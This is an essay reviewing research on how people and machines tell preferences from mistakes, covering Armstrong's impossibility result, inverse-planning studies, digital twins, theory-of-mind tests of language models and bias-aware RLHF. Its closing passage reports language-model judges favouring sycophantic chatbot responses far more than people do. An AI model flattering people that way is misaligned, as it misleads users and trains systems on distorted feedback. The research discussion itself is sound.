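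To use such conclusions as evidence, Armstrong adds a normative assumption: if H and K are both human, H's model of K's preferences and rationality is informative about K's actual preferences and rationality. The sister's opinion is evidence that the saver is weak-willed only if we make this assumption. The assumption allows for the sister being wrong, but it doesn't specify how often people are wrong or about what.

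Armstrong concludes that his theorem and the argument against it are both correct, since the argument relies on assumptions that humans share. Some people reply that these assumptions are obviously true. Armstrong thinks these people hardly disagree with him, because both sides accept the assumptions and draw the same conclusions. They differ over whether these are facts or assumptions we choose to accept because they match our intuitions.

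### Regret, irrelevance and stories

*Normative assumptions* describes several cues that people use to tell wants from mistakes, including regret. If someone says "I shouldn't have done that", we usually infer that they wanted the opposite of what they did. But people can regret either an outcome or the decision that led to it. If the saver says "I wish I still had that money", she tells us something about her values. If she says "I knew it was a mistake when I signed the slip", she also tells us about her planner, because she made a choice she already thought was bad. Armstrong suggests that regrets about decisions help people see themselves as partly irrational.

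People also infer a mistake when something irrelevant changes what a person does. That is why Armstrong calls it a bias when a random number raises a buyer's offer, but not when public flattery does. He places a third case between these two, in which the seller privately compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented buyers offer more. He has not run this experiment, but he would bet on that result. The private insult is the hardest case to judge, because a buyer who refuses a good keyboard over the seller's rudeness may be protecting their self-respect. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that refusal is a mistake.

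These judgements depend partly on the stories people tell about themselves and others. Armstrong observes that these stories usually involve a few complex emotions, such as shame or joy, each covering many situations. We tend to regard a small, isolated preference as a quirk or a compulsion, and to feel that we could lose it without changing who we are. If the saver used only the cash machine by the park, we would probably call that a quirk. But if she worried about ending up like her aunt whenever she saw an old person counting coins, we would probably say that she values security. In the random-number experiment, wanting the product is the only thing that could feature in such a story, so we conclude that the number must have caused a bias.

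Economists often demonstrate irrationality with a *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they start with A, a trader can charge them a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They end up with A again but less money, and the trader can repeat this until they have none. The reader who imagined someone paying for the pleasure of being swayed by random numbers pointed out that a person could enjoy these trades too, in which case the fees would buy something they wanted. Similarly, an observer who didn't know we enjoy a product might think we were being money-pumped whenever we bought it again.

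### Working backwards from a plan

Psychologists have tried to describe mathematically how people infer goals. In *Bayesian theory of mind*, the observer assumes that a person acts roughly rationally, given what they believe, and works backwards from their actions to the beliefs and desires that best explain them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested a simple version that infers only goals. It uses Bayes' rule:

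P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right is how likely the person would be to act this way if they had that goal. The second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose someone walks around a wall that has a gap in it. They could be heading for A, which is easiest to reach by going around, or for B, which is easiest to reach through the gap. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, and people go around the wall 60 per cent of the time when heading for A but 30 per cent when heading for B, A is now twice as likely as B. An observer who thought people preferred inefficient routes would swap the percentages and favour B. Baker and colleagues describe the inference as ill-posed, meaning that the actions alone do not determine the answer, and say it requires strong prior knowledge about people's minds.

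In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of aliens moving through simple mazes with three possible goals. The animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with four models. The first three assume the alien plans approximately rationally, but differ in what goals it can have. The fourth is a simple rule that the alien is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

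Two more experiments tested other kinds of judgement. In one, 16 new people saw the whole path and then judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched an alien travel to its goal from one or more starting points and then predicted its route from a new one. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

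| Model | Goal during the journey | Goal in hindsight | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule about the latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best models fit very well, but none was best at every task. When explaining an alien's journey, people seemed to assume that its goal could change, and when predicting its route, that it might be making a planned stop. The simple rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, failing mainly when the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier ones were informative. For example, after an alien had gone around a wall instead of through a gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even though its latest moves fitted both equally well.

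These results are good evidence about how people infer goals in mazes, but they do not show that people are right about each other's values. The researchers told participants that the aliens were intelligent and moved towards goals, which gave participants much of the assumption that observers need, according to the proof. The researchers also assumed that the aliens knew the whole maze, so participants did not have to separate what an alien wanted from what it believed.

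Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) extends the approach to beliefs, desires and social relations. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends it to errors, since people know that others may have false beliefs, fail to plan ahead or do things by accident. Even 18-month-olds seem to allow for such errors when they work out what somebody is trying to do and offer to help. An observer using such a model could conclude that the saver is weak-willed only if the model includes weak will as a possible error and gives it a reasonable starting probability.

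Armstrong warns that researchers often build their own judgements about people into such models without noticing. They may choose scenarios in which the model's behaviour looks human, or adjust the model until it does. He doesn't object to this as long as they recognise that they are using their own sense of what is rational, not just tuning the model as they would an image-recognition model.

### Guessing motives in games

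Inferring someone's motives is harder than working out where they are going. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studied how people infer motives, using a game in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. The other player can't respond, so the chooser has no reason to bargain or fear retaliation.

Suppose a chooser could have 4 points and leave the other player 1, but chooses 3 points each. The chooser may care about the other player's winnings or may dislike being ahead. A second choice can help distinguish these motives. This time the chooser gets 3 points either way and decides whether the other player gets 3 or 5. Someone who cares about the other player's winnings would choose 5, while someone who only dislikes being ahead would have no reason to prefer either option.

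Stanley and colleagues asked participants to predict what other players would choose, then showed them the actual choices. The researchers modelled participants as assigning probabilities to how strongly a player held each motive and updating them after every choice. This Bayesian model predicted participants' guesses better than the non-Bayesian models they tried. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sorted players into types, such as selfish or generous, which suggests that people treat motives as matters of degree.

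Some of the players were computer programs whose preferences the researchers had set in advance. When people played each other, the researchers had to estimate the choosers' preferences from their choices, using a model of noisy decisions. Most choosers put some value on a stranger's winnings but gave their own about nine times as much weight. They disliked being ahead more than they disliked being behind. Participants correctly expected other players to be mainly self-interested, but at first they expected those players to dislike being behind more than being ahead.

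If the estimates are right, people shared a false expectation about human motives. Observers relying on it could agree with each other and still be wrong about the players. The evidence involves strangers and small stakes, and the sister knows the saver much better than a stranger would. But it does measure a difference between how people commonly expect others to behave and how they actually behave.

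### Inferring one value from another

Nobody has time to reveal everything they value through their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run from one, so nobody could have learned this by watching him. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values staying healthy and a scorpion would threaten that.

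De Font-Reaulx argues that many of our values are connected in this way. We value some outcomes because we expect them to lead to others, so an observer who knows some of our values and beliefs can work out more. He proposes this formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much better or worse the person expects things to go with respect to *x* because of *o*.

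Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 30 per cent without a vaccine and 10 per cent with one. Her expected value is −3 without the vaccine and −1 with it, so the vaccine is worth 2 to her. If she thought she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her. A researcher who applied standard inverse reinforcement learning to her choice to get vaccinated might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. The researcher would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu.

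This seems right as an account of how we know about scorpions, and it could be very useful. De Font-Reaulx points out that statistical methods can predict what music someone will like because many people with similar tastes have already listened to it, but they have little relevant data when something has never happened before. Reasoning from a person's other values can still work. We know people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe because it would destroy so much else they care about.

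The formula is less reliable when *r*(o) matters. The calculation for Miriam set it to zero. If she hates being injected, *r*(o) might be −3, making the value of the vaccine −1 instead of 2. An observer who knew only her views on flu would get the sign wrong. *r*(o) is unlikely to matter for catastrophes, because their effects on other things are so large. It matters more for ordinary novelties, such as a new technology that some people find exciting and others find degrading.

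The method also depends on having interpreted the person's other values correctly. An observer who thinks the saver is weak-willed will infer that she would value a locked account even if nobody knew about it, while one who thinks she only wants to seem respectable will infer that she would not. The formula extends either interpretation to new cases but does not help the observer choose between them. People's values may also be less orderly than the formula requires. The students' social security numbers affected what they would pay for a keyboard, though presumably not what they thought it would do for them.

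De Font-Reaulx himself raises the further problem that someone may value smoking only because they falsely believe it will hardly affect their health. The formula gives smoking a positive value if it uses the person's own beliefs, but a negative one if it uses accurate beliefs. He leaves open which value an AI should act on. We could describe the person as wanting to smoke, or as wanting to be healthy and being mistaken about smoking. Choosing between these descriptions requires a normative assumption.

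### Disagreements about causes and about reason

Joan Miller's 1984 study, which Armstrong cites, found that Americans tended to explain people's behaviour by their traits, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. Researchers have since found similar differences elsewhere. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* describes a study in which participants assigned blame for a medicine mix-up at a children's hospital. Many blamed a careless pharmacy worker, but Chinese participants tended to blame the clinic for failing to check its medicines or monitor its staff.

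In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, people in Los Angeles and Seoul read about six harmful acts and rated how far the situation, rather than the wrongdoer's personal qualities, had caused the harm. The average rating was 3.40 in Los Angeles and 7.06 in Seoul. They also rated whether most people would have done the same thing, with averages of 4.13 in Los Angeles and 7.09 in Seoul. Both gaps were more than twice the standard deviation within either city.

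Such disagreements need not extend to what people want. No one reading about the hospital has to conclude that the worker wanted to harm a child. But the disagreements could affect how people interpret the saver. An observer who looks for causes in her character may think she lacks willpower, while one who looks at her circumstances may notice that her relatives ask for money every month.

Observers may also differ in whether they look for wants at all. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard lists several possible explanations for a woman jiggling her leg. She may think it will help her lose weight, her mother-in-law may be making her nervous, or she may have had three cups of coffee. Only the first explains the jiggling by something she is trying to achieve. Lillard also reports that in the 1920s the Azande of central Africa used witchcraft to explain some behaviour that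 Americans would attribute to the person. The Ilongot of the Philippines had a concept, *rinawa*, that covered thought and feeling but also health, fertility and social relations, and they believed plants had it too.

Lillard uses these differences to challenge theories that people are born with the concepts they use to understand minds. Psychologists had developed these theories mainly by studying Europeans and Americans, and Lillard thinks they may have mistaken the effects of culture for biological development. Children may consider many kinds of explanation and keep those that the people around them use. The infant studies cited by Baker and colleagues suggest that some of the abilities people use to understand minds appear early. Six-month-olds interpret simple movements as aimed at a goal, and infants under a year old expect a moving shape to take an efficient route, though recognising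 weak will requires much more than this.

Armstrong's explanation can still hold if culture supplies some of E, because it requires only that observers have similar machinery. However, we should then expect less agreement between cultures than within them, and the agreement could change over time. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* revisits a classic experiment in which Chinese students were more likely than American students to explain a cartoon fish's movements by external factors. Its title indicates that young people in China may no longer fit that contrast neatly.

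People from the same culture also disagree about which choices are rational. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example that works like a lottery in which one of 100 tickets is drawn at random. In the first choice, you can take $1 million for certain or a gamble in which 89 tickets pay $1 million, 10 pay $5 million and one pays nothing. In the second, you can take a gamble in which 11 tickets pay $1 million or one in which 10 tickets pay $5 million, and the other tickets pay nothing. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the gamble on $5 million in the second.

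This breaks a standard rule of decision theory called *independence*, under which people should ignore whatever is the same under both options. The same 89 tickets pay $1 million under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Allais thought it could be reasonable to treat the two choices differently, because certainty matters. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the rule, reversed one of his own choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

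In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would also change their minds. As Mongin (2017) describes, they gave participants an argument against whatever they had chosen and let them choose again. After reading the arguments, 17 of 29 participants made the choices that Allais defended. But in a second experiment, new participants rated the arguments before choosing, and their ratings favored one side while their choices favored the other. Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion.

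In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for Savage's view. They asked people whether they wanted to follow six rules of rational choice, including independence, and about 85 per cent said yes to a typical rule. Only about 10 per cent wanted to follow deliberately unreasonable versions, so people were not just agreeing to everything. Many participants then broke rules they had chosen. When the researchers pointed this out, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

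An observer could reasonably call a choice a mistake if the person changes it after seeing the conflict. But in many cases, people reject the independence rule or leave the conflict unresolved. If the observer assumes that rationality requires independence, people who value certainty will seem to be making mistakes, but without that assumption, some real mistakes will look like preferences.

### Whether agreement shows accuracy

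The saver's sister, her neighbours and the saver herself might all agree that she is weak-willed. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they had reached this conclusion independently and by different methods. But if their minds work in similar ways and they have learned the same stories about money and temptation, they may all be making the same mistake, and asking more people like them would add little evidence.

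A reader of *Humans interpreting humans* suggested that people have evolved to show each other their goals, so another agent may be able to reconstruct those goals from what people do. But the reader also suggested that what people call their goals may sometimes be only signals. Two people may both understand that one is angry with the other, while an outside observer cannot tell whether the anger is a passing tantrum, a joke, a performance or a commitment to kill. Their shared understanding helps them deal with each other, whether or not it accurately describes what the angry person wants.

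If the saver's values are partly defined by how people interpret her, as Armstrong thinks, a shared convention may be part of what makes an interpretation correct. But he expects the convention to be reliable only in familiar situations. He considers *Star Trek* characters more familiar than people in seventh-century China, because writers based the characters on modern humans, while the people in China would have had very different ideas about society, hierarchy and good behaviour. Both are still close to us compared with other minds that could exist, including people who had altered their own minds. Armstrong expects our empathy and our predictions to start failing with these more distant minds.

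## Whether a machine can acquire this skill from labels and text

A machine does not start with a human theory of mind. Developers could try to give it one by labelling examples of wants and mistakes, and by training it on what people have written about each other. In *Learning human preferences* (August 2020), Armstrong described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how this might go.

### A few labels and a large library

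In the optimistic scenario, people label a small set of examples, which Armstrong calls D. They might tell the machine that anchoring in a particular experiment is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often overlook actions they have never seen before. Programmers may also add labels without meaning to when they correct an obvious mistake. From D, the machine forms its own categories of preference, belief and bias.

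D contains far too little to describe anybody's values. Armstrong hopes it would let the machine learn from a much larger body of information, D′, which includes psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Without D, the machine could treat all of D′ as speech acts, as we might treat the speeches of a dishonest politician. The impossibility result would then apply to the saver's behaviour and D′ together, even if the machine were given every human being's policy. Any simple pattern it found in all this behaviour would probably mix preferences, beliefs and biases. With D, the machine would have a rough idea of what a preference is, so it could start to learn from what people write about preferences. That would improve the idea and help the machine recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

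A machine that has learned a few of a person's values can also use them to recognise that person's mistakes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the machine has already learned that Ben hates anchovies, it can use this as evidence that he picked the wrong can.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Hearing a high number may raise what someone will pay for wine, just as eating salty crisps may raise what they will pay for water. Anchoring has much less in common with racial bias, or with hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one had known it would happen. Some biases may therefore resemble preferences more than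 other biases. The brain also reuses its parts. For example, the moral concern with purity draws on disgust.

The machine would still form three categories that fit the labelled examples in this scenario, but its "preference" category might be a mixture of all three. Developers could add more labels, but large errors would reappear in cases the labels didn't cover. Sammy Martin, who proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of, thinks the comparison would help somewhat even here, since racial bias affects the two differently.

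### Herodotus on war

Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a remark attributed to the Greek historian Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. This looks like unusually good data because it ranks three outcomes and compares the gaps between them. If peace scores 0 and war scores −1, civil strife scores −2.

No sensible reader would use the remark like that. We would want to know whether it is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and how warfare and people's preferences have changed since. To adjust for these things, we rely on our theory of mind and on what we already know about people's preferences, beliefs and biases. A machine that lacks this knowledge can't use the remark to acquire it. It may predict that such a man would write such a sentence, but then the sentence is only another piece of behaviour. Psychology papers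 present the same problem, because their authors write for human readers and leave out what any human would assume.

Greater intelligence alone would not help. Armstrong notes that even AIXI, a theoretical superintelligence that no real computer could run, would fail to classify images if the labels were wrong or the examples left ambiguous cases unresolved. If every photograph labelled "dog" shows a dog on grass, the photographs do not determine whether the label also covers a dog on a sofa. Similarly, "anchoring is a bias" does not determine whether paying more after a compliment is also a bias.

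Armstrong argues that the question of how to interpret people may be badly posed, in which case no algorithm would be good enough to answer it, even though people interpret each other easily. Computers often struggle with things that people find easy (Moravec's paradox), but a better algorithm is usually the remedy. The machine could instead try to find and copy the part of the human brain that interprets other people. In the optimistic scenario, a few examples and the Wikipedia page on theory of mind would be enough to find that part. In the pessimistic one, it is entangled with the rest of the brain, and the machine would need a human theory of mind to pick it out.

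The circle may not be complete, because a rough idea of preferences could improve with reading. But it could also get worse, as it did for Armstrong's alien observer. The two scenarios differ on which would happen, and argument alone seems unlikely to settle that.

### How much to teach first

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong had earlier proposed teaching the machine about important emotions and personal narratives before letting it interpret answers. It would not have to recognise them perfectly, since people don't either. It could then ask its own questions, often using the categories it had learned, and people would give feedback on its conclusions. For example, it might notice that the saver looks ashamed at the bank counter and ask whether she is ashamed of taking the money out or of having so little. Armstrong thinks that categories drawn from our narratives would hint at what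 we consider important. He also expects people to give more useful feedback about some categories than about others.

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about value learning, would leave more to the machine. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* responds to a later, more detailed plan, in which Armstrong proposed to collect people's simple comparisons, each with its context, and combine them by a set procedure. Steiner likens this to the early years of image recognition, when researchers designed features by hand. Much larger models with almost no hand-designed features eventually did better. Steiner suspects that big models could also solve some of the problems that Armstrong designed separate steps for.

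But Steiner doesn't think training a big model to predict people would be enough. He thinks values appear only at a certain level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and that an AI scored on prediction alone would be pushed towards lower levels. For example, wanting to be "healthy" and wanting one's organs to be in a certain state might lead to the same treatments today. With better technology, someone who wanted to be healthy might accept becoming a cyborg, while someone who wanted their organs in that state would object.

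A critic replied in the comments that human brains also differ in how they encode the world, yet travellers can learn what foreigners value. The critic thought an AI only needed to generalise better. It could find every reasonable way of extending the examples it had been given, invent cases where these gave different answers, and ask people about those cases. Steiner answered that generalising well can mean different things. A program that has learned to turn handwritten numbers up to 20 into binary may handle new handwriting and still get 33 wrong. He also worried that the cases the AI was least sure about would be the hardest for people too. People might answer confidently anyway, and the AI would treat their answers as strong evidence.

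### Language models as a test

Language models are the closest thing we have to a test of these ideas. Developers first train them to predict an enormous amount of text, which contains much of D′, and then train them on people's ratings and examples, which are labels like those in D. The match is imperfect because Armstrong's machine gets its labels first, and because the text already contains many labels, since people constantly write that somebody was lying or made a mistake. Still, the optimistic scenario suggests that models should handle new cases much as people do, while the pessimistic one suggests that they should do well on familiar cases but make large errors when the cases change.

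Neither kind of result could refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Predicting the saver's behaviour is not the same as interpreting it. A model that agreed with her sister would have learned the sister's assumptions from text and labels, rather than deducing them from what the saver does. Such agreement would still be a considerable success for anyone who thinks human judgement is the right standard.

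### False beliefs and altered stories

In a classic test of theory of mind, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early history of such tests with AI. For a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski asked an assistant who did not know the hypothesis to write 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman had changed such stories slightly, for example by making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person could now see the popcorn.

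Ullman's examples may be in newer models' training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote two new items for each of seven kinds of alteration and tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models got most items right for five of the seven kinds. On these five, Claude scored 100 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 70 per cent without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the label "nike shoes" for it, and then reads the label. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when asked why.

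Every model failed every item with the other two kinds of alteration, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one kind. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. They attribute the improvement since GPT-3 to models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new form of reasoning about minds. The test has only 14 items, and stronger models have appeared since. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, also concludes that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that simple changes easily make them fail. This roughly matches the pessimistic scenario, although the errors have become much rarer.

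Researchers have also looked inside models to see how they solve these tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study of two small models in which researchers could identify, from the models' internal states, what a character believed separately from what was true. Changing these states changed the models' answers, including on tasks the researchers had not used to find the states. So training on text can produce something like the distinction between a belief and a fact.

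The mechanism may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components, mainly in a Qwen model, that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the representation was an outdated photograph, and in a task that used no natural language. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models also have a mechanism specific to beliefs. If models rely on detecting a mismatch with reality, their ability may not extend to wants, because wants, unlike beliefs, are not true or false.

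In a test published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people read a story in which Alice puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and her sister moves it to the red one while Alice is out. Researchers asked GPT-5 to predict how people would respond when asked where Alice would look. It predicted that 80 to 85 per cent would choose the blue container, but only 59 to 71 per cent did. Around half of its reasoning traces mentioned published findings, such as that 80 to 90 per cent of people choose the original container, though those findings typically come from simpler versions with two containers. GPT-5 used the papers as information, as Armstrong hoped a machine would, but did not adjust for the change in context the way a careful reader of Herodotus would.

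### Predicting what a person will say and do

Other studies use language models to imitate particular people, based on what those people have said about themselves. Researchers call these imitations *digital twins*. In the best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave the transcripts to a language model and had it predict each person's answers to a long-running national survey.

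The study became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure compares the model with the people themselves. They answered the survey again two weeks later and often changed their answers, and the model was 85 per cent as accurate as they were at reproducing their original ones. Allowing for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but it makes the result look more impressive than it is, because the model got fewer than 85 per cent of the answers right.

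In a later revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the plain figures. Participants also played economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone else or entrust to them. Errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
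| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The best of these predictions scores 92 per cent relative to people's own consistency, but predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent on the same measure.

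What people said about themselves helped the model predict their other answers, but not their choices when money was at stake. For those choices, the model did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. People's choices were fairly stable, so in principle they could have been predicted better. The model's predictions were too close to the choices that would earn the most money, and more information about the person did not correct this. An AI that had interviewed the saver might therefore predict her other answers quite well and still be wrong about the bank.

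Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on the twins and the people they represented. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.20, so the twins' answers only slightly helped predict which people would answer higher or lower than others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not do notably better.

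The language model was only part of the problem. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome on the actual answers of up to 650 other participants. The correlation between these models' predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29, which suggests that 500 answers contain less information about a person than one might expect.

The twins' biases also differed from people's. In a well-known experiment on default options, the twins strongly favoured the default, as people do in published studies. In a newly designed experiment on the same bias, they did not. Peng and colleagues think the models' training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. If so, the models had learned that people show this bias in that experiment, but not when else people show it.

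Later results are better, at least for surveys. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household survey not designed for this, and their best method correctly predicted 78.8 per cent of answers to 183 held-out questions. Park and colleagues' revision also addresses Peng and colleagues' complaint that twins resemble the underlying model more than the person. Simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the person on 73 per cent of survey answers and a generic simulation on 64 per cent. When the simulations were given only basic facts about the person, they matched the person on 61 per cent and the generic simulation on 75 per cent.

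*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to interpretation. It sorts each person's answers into background, how they approach choices, and what they prefer, and examines whether this helps a model predict their other answers. The last two categories are much like a planner and a reward function, so better predictions would not show that the sorting was correct.

### Telling a bias from a preference

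Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, asked language models to judge whether a choice looks biased. They then used the judgement to set *b*, the reliability parameter in the standard model of comparisons. If *d* is the judged probability that a choice reflects a bias, then

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − d)))

where *t* is a threshold and *k* controls how sharply *b* changes around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that is probably sound (d = 0.1) gets a *b* of 0.98, and one that is probably biased (d = 0.9) gets 0.02. A model learning from these choices would almost ignore the second.

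On 205 questions covering eight biases, GPT-5.2 picked out the biased answer 98 per cent of the time without any labelled examples. A much smaller model, Mistral 7B, judged a larger collection covering 29 biases. For some of these, it consistently called the sound answer biased. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where this happened and reverse the model's judgements, after which it was right 82 per cent of the time. This is a small version of what Armstrong hoped D would do, since the model could already tell the two kinds of answer apart and a few labels were enough to establish which kind was biased.

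The method also worked well in training. Horter and colleagues made a training set in which the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. A model trained on it in the usual way, with a fixed *b*, gave the sound answer 2 per cent of the time. With the adjusted *b*, the model gave the sound answer 68 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before any training. But the adjustment made almost no difference for four of the biases, where the judge did little better than chance.

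These results are encouraging for biases that psychologists have already named. Many of the questions have a right answer. In one example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers also simulated the biased choices instead of collecting them from people. The test therefore leaves out cases where people disagree about what counts as a bias, such as refusing a good keyboard because the seller was rude. Because *b* never falls below zero, the method can discount a choice but can't treat it as evidence for the opposite. If the saver is weak-willed, the method could only ignore her withdrawals.

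Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic. They reply that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. But the judgment that people are less rational in those cases is also a normative assumption, borrowed from psychologists.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that older models can misread simple choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. These choices show only that people want more money. Yet GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, and both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical. But their prompt also said that people tend to treat the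 two currencies differently, and introduced the choices as examples. A human reader might well have drawn the same conclusion as GPT-4o, and the experiment had no human participants for comparison.

By contrast, *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked why somebody made a choice. It argues that the models learn from text the kinds of reasons people tend to have, which is what the optimistic scenario requires. But it also discusses earlier work in which models trained directly on choices generalised in strange ways. So a model that can explain people's choices may not use that ability when it is trained on those choices.

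### Polite answers and follow-up questions

De Haan and colleagues also gave their models the Strange Stories test, in which people say things that are not literally true and the reader has to explain why. All the models correctly explained the lies, jokes and white lies, but they were less reliable with sarcasm and double bluffs. In one story, a bag of flour bursts while a boy is cleaning a kitchen, and his father walks in and remarks how clean everything is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but decided the father had not yet noticed the mess. GPT-5 made no mistakes.

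A model that passes this test can recognise a white lie when the story reveals the truth, but nothing in the saver's interview reveals whether she really wants a pension. Peng and colleagues' results are less promising for cases like hers, because their twins matched people less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and seemed to give that answer more often than people did. A twin of the saver might say that she wants to save whether or not she would say so herself.

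An AI can also ask for clarification. In Park and colleagues' study, an AI conducted the interviews, following a fixed list of topics and improvising follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The interviews predicted survey answers as well as a written survey did, and randomly removing 80 per cent of a transcript only reduced accuracy from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. These comparisons don't show how much the follow-up questions contributed. The interviewer was also trying to draw out a life story, whereas Steiner's critic wanted questions that would decide between interpretations. An AI that suspected the saver of giving the respectable answer would have to find a question that weak-willed people answer differently from people who are just being respectable, and it would need a theory of mind to think of one.

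### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A model that can describe human values accurately will not necessarily act on them. Optimists can argue that the description is the harder part. Once a model has the right concepts, developers can refer to them in ordinary language and train the model to act on them. They attempt this when they instruct a chatbot to be fair or considerate. Steiner considered this idea in 2019 and called it "cheating", because a very powerful predictor might learn meanings for the words that differ from ours, but he accepted that it might work in practice.

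Abels and colleagues found some support for the optimists, since the AI models in their games broadly followed the priorities they were assigned. The exact balance between priorities showed up less reliably. Abels and colleagues suggest that the models may have translated the instructions into choices imperfectly, that the games may not have distinguished the priorities well enough, or that their own assumptions about how the models choose may have been wrong.

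Yechiam and Tarabeih's other experiments suggest the opposite. The researchers showed GPT-4o the summary of a scientific paper reporting that people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as equal gains, then offered it a series of bets. GPT-4o weighed losses about 80 per cent more heavily than gains, compared with about 10 per cent when it had read no paper. It copied the tendency even though the summary described it as a bias. But the researchers had told it to answer using only the information provided, so it may have taken the paper as a guide to how it should choose. The study also used models that are now old.

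Language models used in place of human judges can also depart from people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and language models rated chatbot responses. The language models favoured sycophantic responses about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and people about 50 per cent. Developers who replaced human raters with these models would train chatbots to flatter people more than people want.

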